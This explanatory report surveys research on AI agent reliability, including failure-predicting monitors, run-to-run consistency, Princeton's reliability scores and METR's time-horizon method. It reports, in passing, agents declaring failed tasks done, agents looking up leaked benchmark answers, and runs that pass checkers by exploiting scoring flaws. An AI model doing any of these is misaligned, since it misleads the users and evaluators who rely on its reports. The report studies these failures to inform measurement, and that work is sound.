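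Other work is a little more encouraging. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found every tested model overconfident, but most were better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would pass and tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except among Claude models. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to mid-2026, found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but that discrimination had improved on only one of two benchmarks.

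### Hard tasks or bad runs?

A program that watches the agent work could also forecast the outcome, and published monitors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how such figures can mislead in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent attempted two tasks from the Django web framework ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but an AUROC of 0.5 within either task, because it gives all ten runs the same forecast.

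That predictor would help a user decide which task to delegate, but not whether to stop a run in progress or which of ten finished patches to reject.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, monitors applied early in a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. They calculated that stopping bad runs early would become worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal grew stronger later in a run for some weaker agents. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small language model to read the first 20,000 tokens of a run, and its within-task score was 0.50.

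Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated restarting the runs that looked bad. Under a fixed token budget, this solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share of runs at random. Nearly all of the gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. Letting every run continue worked even better in 216 of 224 settings.

An agent's reasoning may show signs of trouble that its final message omits. *CURA* (2026) examined one run of each of 361 computer-use tasks and searched the agent's reasoning for remarks such as "I've been going in circles". Such remarks appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. In five of the six failed runs that the paper quotes, the agent still ended by declaring the task done.

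A user who checked only the runs with such remarks would check 190 results instead of 361 and miss 12 failures. Among the unchecked results, 7% would be wrong, which is an improvement on the 20% overall but still above the 4% in the cost example. Each task was run only once, so the remarks may mark hard tasks rather than bad runs. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which left more room for such remarks.

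### Agreement between runs

Running the agent twice and comparing the answers gives a signal of whether they are right, without relying on the agent's stated confidence. Suppose agent A answers yes-or-no questions. Its two runs agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, the answer is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. On tasks where wrong answers never coincide, two matching answers are always right.

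Agreement, like majority voting, doesn't help against a mistake that the agent makes every time, and different models can also share mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, three models forecast before the runs whether each task would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

Knowing how earlier runs turned out is much more informative. Using runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues forecast each run from the same model's other results on that task, with an AUROC of 0.894. Forecasts based on a recording of the run itself reached only 0.726. However, forecasting from earlier results requires someone to have checked them. A company can build up that record for a recurring job, such as a monthly report, but a new task has none. Agent B's consistency is useful for recurring jobs because after one round of checks, the user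 knows which four tasks to keep.

### Can people foresee the failures?

People often judge an AI system as they would a person. In experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and didn't fully learn its particular strengths and weaknesses.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) explains how a better model can do worse in use when people misjudge which questions it will get right. Suppose an old model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, so people give it only easy questions and 10% of its answers are wrong. A new model is better at both, getting 95% and 40% right. After seeing its good answers, people give it hard questions half the time, and the error rate rises to 32.5%.

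In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail on the questions people expect to be difficult. They gave 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, questions on topics such as addition, anagrams, geography and science. Accuracy fell as the questions became harder for people, so human judgement could partly predict failures. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Reviewers also frequently overlooked wrong answers to difficult questions, so the cost example is optimistic in assuming that a 10-minute check catches every failure.

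Those models are long out of date, and they answered single questions rather than working as agents. Later studies still find that human judgements of difficulty are informative. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. Their accuracy followed human experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility, but not the models' own ratings.

For agents, the best evidence comes from LiveClawBench, whose developers sorted its tasks into three difficulty levels. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the 17 models failed 31% of runs at the easiest level, 71% at the middle one and 96% at the hardest. Difficulty level and subject area together predicted success with an AUROC of 0.826, without any information about the agent or the run.

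An ordinary user may not be able to match that, because a benchmark's developers know much more about their tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson predicted success on coding tasks with an AUROC of 0.863, but two of the most useful predictors were the size of the codebase and how scattered the correct fix was. Nobody has the correct fix before the work begins, although a programmer who knows the code might guess how many places will need to change. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the text of the request and the name of the project, and got an AUROC of about 0.6.

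A user can therefore use task type and difficulty to decide which jobs to do themselves, such as those at LiveClawBench's hardest level. Task type and difficulty are much weaker grounds for skipping checks. Even at the easiest level, nearly a third of runs failed, and a user with the costs in the example could stop checking only if fewer than about one in 24 failed.

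## Whether agents have become more consistent as they became more capable

Newer agents solve far more benchmark tasks than those of 2024. Testing whether they also succeed more consistently requires running old and new models several times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of that result is due to how they scored reliability.

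### Fifteen models, five runs each

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions with short, exact answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second is the set of 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench.

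The researchers then varied the requests and the test environment. GPT-4o rewrote every request in five ways, imitating people who type in a hurry. Test software made some tool calls fail and changed the format of data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

Princeton's dashboard gives the final scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. All measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

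| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions on each run | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions on each run | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar use of resources on each run | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
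| Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It improved moderately over time on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-web tasks do.

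Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order. Some of that gap in consistency is unavoidable, because two runs can have the same mix of actions without having the same order. Resource use also varied. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, so the same question can easily use 50% more resources on another run.

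Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, but the test was mild. Each call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. Only about 2% of calls would therefore have returned an error to the agent. In the Claw-Eval experiment, much higher rates of tool failure lowered pass^3 sharply.

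Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more. An agent that scored 46.7% on GAIA kept only 69% of that accuracy on the reworded versions. But the rewordings didn't always preserve the difficulty of the task. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the new version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Other rewordings may have accidentally made tasks harder.

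The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that an average can't hide rare, severe failures. On safety, the newest agents broke fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged the violations, and it can make mistakes.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

A comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), shows details that the averages hide. The figures come from Princeton's GAIA table and its pages on the two agents, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

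| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency hardly moved.

Calibration improved on both benchmarks, but GPT-5.5's stated confidence on τ-bench doesn't seem to have been any lower than GPT-5.2's. Rabanser and colleagues found all the agents overconfident there. If the two GPT models were overconfident at every confidence level, their calibration scores imply an average stated confidence of about 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's confidence was more accurate mainly because its success rate was higher, and so closer to the confidence it stated.

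Discrimination rose on one benchmark and fell on the other, which matches the wider pattern in the study. The τ-bench figure is a rough estimate because GPT-5.5 failed only about 27 of its 130 airline runs.

The Princeton researchers say that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA. This is consistent with its outcome consistency results, but its overall reliability score was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the version of GPT-5.2 shown here (the study also tested one with medium reasoning effort). Most of that increase came from robustness, because GPT-5.2 had handled tool faults unusually badly.

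### The accuracy floor

Outcome consistency can't move freely while accuracy changes. Let a be an agent's accuracy, which is the average of its per-task success rates, and let V be the variance of those rates between tasks. The average of 2p − 1 is then 2a − 1. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2p_i-1)^2=(2a-1)^2+4V$$

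Because V can't be negative, an agent with accuracy a has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². Agents A and B both have 60% accuracy, so their minimum score is 0.04. Agent A scores exactly 0.04, while agent B's variance of 0.24 raises its score to 1.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.36 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.64 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.81 |
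| 1% or 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that fails 95% of the time has the same high floor as one that succeeds 95% of the time.

The lower half of the accuracy range matters more for the historical trend. Many of the older agents scored between 10% and 35% on GAIA, where failing most tasks counts as being consistent. As an agent improves from 13% to 50%, the lowest outcome consistency score it can get drops from 0.55 to zero. A flat score over that range can therefore hide real progress.

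In Princeton's GAIA table, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with agents that are 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% accurate. These four agents are equally consistent but not equally dependable.

The share of variance that lies between tasks doesn't have this floor. Corrected for the small number of runs, it is about 56% for the least accurate agent and between 70% and 77% for the four most accurate. Across all 15 agents on GAIA, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.3 with outcome consistency and 0.5 with the variance share. Fifteen agents are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the results suggest that more capable agents are somewhat more consistent and that the published score understates this trend.

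GPT-5.5 is an exception on both measures. Its outcome consistency on GAIA is the third lowest of the 15, and only about 47% of its variance lies between tasks.

The floor also makes it harder to interpret the finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Smaller models fail more tasks every time, which raises their consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for agents that became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. For the finding about model size, they suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs, which may also be right.

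The predictability score is linked to accuracy in a different way. It equals 1 minus the Brier score, so if an agent always claims to be 100% sure, its predictability equals its accuracy. As it solves more tasks, its predictability rises, although its forecasts are still useless. Predictability also varies more than any other part of the overall score, from 0.43 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 to 0.84 for consistency. It is a large part of the reason overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard.

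### Is reliability separate from capability?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. At 80% accuracy, for example, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The February 2026 preprint of the study went further and called all four dimensions independent of raw capability. That is too strong as a description of the scores, because the lowest possible outcome consistency depends on accuracy.

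Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that this holds only in the limit and is irrelevant in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and the paper expects researchers to keep writing harder ones. In the meantime, developers can target their debugging and deploy an agent safely with guardrails if it always fails the same tasks, but not if it fails unpredictably.

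The reply is right about today's agents on GAIA. It is less convincing about future agents, because the floor takes effect well before they reach a perfect score. Harder benchmarks also don't make a company's own work harder. If an agent handles 99% of a firm's invoices correctly, the firm has little reason to care that it scores 60% on a new test.

How much the remaining failures matter depends on their consequences, and the researchers have a better argument on this point. In *New Paper*, their post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider an agent that is right 99% of the time. They think that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% (one failure in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000) before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

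At 95% accuracy, the outcome consistency scale can make the difference between predictable and random failures look small. An agent that always fails the same 5% of tasks scores 1, while one that fails at random still scores 0.81.

The post also acknowledges that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. This is their judgement, and their data can't show whether it is right.

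### Corrections and limits

The preprint contained two errors. One was in its formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to any task where the five runs didn't all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The range of 30% to 75% in the researchers' post comes from that formula, so it shows how often all five runs agreed. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

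The other problem was leaked answers. While working on GAIA, agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went directly to online copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer tends to be right every time, so this could have inflated both accuracy and consistency. Princeton blocked access to both sources before producing the final results.

The evidence is still limited, because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and ran each with only one scaffold. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many programmers use and which could give different results.

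The temperature settings may favour the older models. The researchers used temperature 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so those models ran at their makers' defaults. Only one of the five models from 2024 is a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten released since. The effect is probably small, because temperature 0 didn't make programming agents' scores any steadier in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues.

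### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The Princeton results stop at May 2026. For the models of autumn 2026, the broadest repeated test is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, so tools and scaffolds can't cause the failures. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

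The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model answered correctly and consistently across variants and repeated tries. The best model reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

On average, these five failed the stricter test on one family in seven. They would still look excellent by the Princeton measure, because outcome consistency can't be below 0.85 at 96% accuracy.

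Each of the 12 weaker models that Kelly and colleagues highlight had a 98.5% or higher chance of getting at least one right answer in four tries at a family, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Nearly all of them could do nearly all of the tasks, but they differed in how often they made mistakes. On questions this easy, becoming more capable largely means becoming more consistent.

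The exam included an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in at least one of four tries, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so a model that works only with text might do considerably better.

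Smaller studies of recent models give mixed results. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) tested models on the same 25 solvable problems three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 on all three, although the margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped. The study also gave models 30 flawed problems that they should have rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them on its three runs. Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, was more consistent, rejecting 28, 29 and 28.

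An opinion survey has no right answers, so it has no accuracy floor. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models took the same survey repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 changed its answers between two rounds 5% of the time, compared with 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 13% for the average model. Giving stable opinions is very different from handling refunds reliably, but the spread shows that models differ in consistency even where ability can't raise the score.

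The strongest case for treating consistency as separate from accuracy comes from the Thinkingbox business tasks. GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent there than the older GPT-5.4, although it completed fewer tasks on an average run (58% against 65%). At those averages, the accuracy floor is below 0.1 for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

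## How a 50% time horizon is computed

Equal scores on two benchmarks may reflect very different levels of ability. METR's 50% time horizon addresses this by expressing an agent's ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks twice, in January and November 2026.

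### Tasks and the people who time them

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task. Where the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

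METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' time estimates instead.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits the next step, which uses the logarithm of time.

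Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. Outside the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. If the people who gave up would have needed the longest, the measured task lengths are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's contractors have never seen the software before, whereas a professional usually works on a familiar project, so the measured task times are longer. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" is therefore two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. At the same ratios, someone who knows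 the project well might finish it in 7 to 24 minutes.

### From runs to a curve

METR chooses a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent several times on every task in the main set. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and by 2026 METR's standard was six.

Some runs pass the checker by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR looks for these with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish its work. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

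Each task now has a human time, t, and a share of runs in which the agent succeeded, S. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted chance is 50%, whatever the slope. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, its predicted chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. A larger β would make the drop steeper.

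On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two. This scale fits the data fairly well, but not exactly. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rose, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

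To find h and β, the software looks for the values that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i w_i\Big[S_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-S_i)\ln\big(1-p(t_i)\big)\Big]$$

METR fits a separate curve for each agent, choosing the one that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. To do this, it maximizes a sum with one term per task. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the agent's results on that task, averaged over runs and multiplied by a weight, w.

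The weights stop families of similar tasks from dominating the result. By early 2026, METR had about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. A task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different tasks and runs. The software draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task in the same way, and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

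These intervals are wide, but comparisons between models are more certain than the intervals suggest. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

### What the length refers to

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

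The length must also be for one connected piece of work. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a programmer can't easily divide up an hour of debugging, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

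A user also can't infer an agent's chance of success on a particular task from its 50% horizon. Suppose the ten tasks faced by agents A and B each take a person one hour and each come from a different family, and the agents have the same results on all other tasks. Since p(t) is the same for all ten tasks, only the total of their S values affects the sum in the fitting formula. Agent A contributes ten scores of 0.6, and agent B contributes six scores of 1 and four of 0. Both totals are 6, so the two agents get the same curve and time horizon.

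Agent B's interval would be somewhat wider, because its average changes more when the bootstrap draws different tasks. But a reader couldn't infer from a wide interval that an agent is like B, since a shortage of tasks also widens it. The published figure doesn't show that GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third.

The figure also applies mainly to software work. METR found that time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

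### Why 50%?

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% threshold from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse tests. The theory expresses a test-taker's ability as the question difficulty at which they have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The 50% point is also the easiest to measure. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the steepness of the curve is βp(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, so a small error in the success rate there changes the estimated task length very little. With a slope of 1, the task lengths for 50% and 51% success differ by only 4%, while those for 98% and 99% differ by a factor of two. METR gives related reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

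The choice of 50% makes little difference for tracking progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. That is a good reason to use 50% to chart progress over several years, but it doesn't mean that a 50% chance of success is good enough for a user.

### The trend up to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, it is multiplied by about 3.4 each year.

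| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The last figure comes from the larger task set of January 2026, so it isn't strictly comparable with the ones above it.

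Time horizons already seemed to be growing faster in 2025. The model o3 was above the long-run trend, and the doubling time on METR's tasks, estimated from 2024 models alone, was 143 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The intervals widened as the horizons grew. METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper bound more than 12 times the lower bound.

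### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where the curve crosses 50%, including many that the agent usually fails, to locate that point. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), raised the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models. But people had timed only five of those 31 tasks, and the other lengths were estimates.

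Opus 4.6 arrived a few weeks later. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the upper end of the interval depends heavily on which tasks the bootstrap draws. If a draw leaves out several of the tasks that Opus fails, the curve can cross 50% at a much greater length. This makes the interval lopsided. Its upper end is 5.5 times the 12-hour estimate, which is only 2.3 times the lower end.

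A handful of tasks could also change the estimate a lot. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of its own statistical model that left out the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and about five tasks accounted for most of the difference. Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on the public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere, so the scores are probably legitimate.

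The same analysis found that an agent's estimated horizon can fall when its record on very easy tasks improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When the analyst changed the data so that it succeeded at all of them, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve can fit a few failures on easy tasks only by sloping gently, and a gentle slope means it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop steeply. Fitting other reasonable curves instead of the logistic one lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

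Errors in the task lengths add uncertainty that the bootstrap doesn't account for. The METR analysis estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are likely to be rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the analysis couldn't exclude any reduction between 0 and 60%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that allowing for uncertain human times widens the intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

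Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly subtracted a penalty of β² from the sum it was maximising, after multiplying that sum by ten. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are meant to keep estimates from following noise in the data, but this one made every curve too shallow. A strong agent succeeds at most of the tasks, so nearly all of its data are on tasks shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve that stays close to those successes crosses 50% at a longer task length. For a weak agent, which fails most tasks, the crossing moves towards shorter tasks.

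Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Even the largest change was small compared with the width of the interval for Opus 4.6. But the mistake exaggerated the growth in horizons, because it raised the newest models' figures and tended to lower the oldest models'.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

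### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

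*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The "week" is rounded and means roughly 40 hours of work.

At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The figures agree only roughly, because the task sets differ and the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November.

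Cotra's forecasts suggest how hard the pace has been to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March, after Opus 4.6, the guess had risen to over 100 hours.

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the long-run trend continued, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours in spring 2027, assuming that the trend continues and that METR can still find enough tasks to measure it.

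Tasks with no automatic checker may be the harder problem. Fitting a logistic curve requires a pass or fail for every run, and on these tasks people first have to agree on what counts as a pass. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to score, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

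## From 50% to 80% and 99%: how far the time horizon shrinks

The logistic curve behind the 50% time horizon also gives a horizon for every other success level. A user who can tolerate one failure in five needs the 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%. In METR's published figures, the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon for most recent models, and about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6.

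### Converting one horizon into another

As before, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. To find the task length t at which the predicted chance of success is p, solve the equation of the curve for t:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}\;\Longrightarrow\;\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\beta}=\frac{1}{p}-1\;\Longrightarrow\;t=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At p = 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1, so t equals h. At p = 0.8 it equals 1/4, which makes the 80% horizon h(1/4)^(1/β), and at p = 0.99 it equals 1/99. For any two success rates, the ratio between their horizons therefore depends only on the slope β. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1, and a sixteenth when β = 0.5, where success falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

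METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted when the model came out. Those two numbers determine the slope:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(1/4)}{\ln(25/137)}=\frac{-1.386}{-1.701}\approx 0.81$$

On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task, and its 90% horizon is about 9 minutes.

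The true slope is probably a little steeper, because METR calculated GPT-5's figures before removing the mistaken penalty from its software. That penalty generally lowered 80% horizons for both weak and strong models.

### The published pairs

Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists newer pairs from METR's data file as of October 2026. The table adds GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study. The last two columns follow from the formula.

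| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
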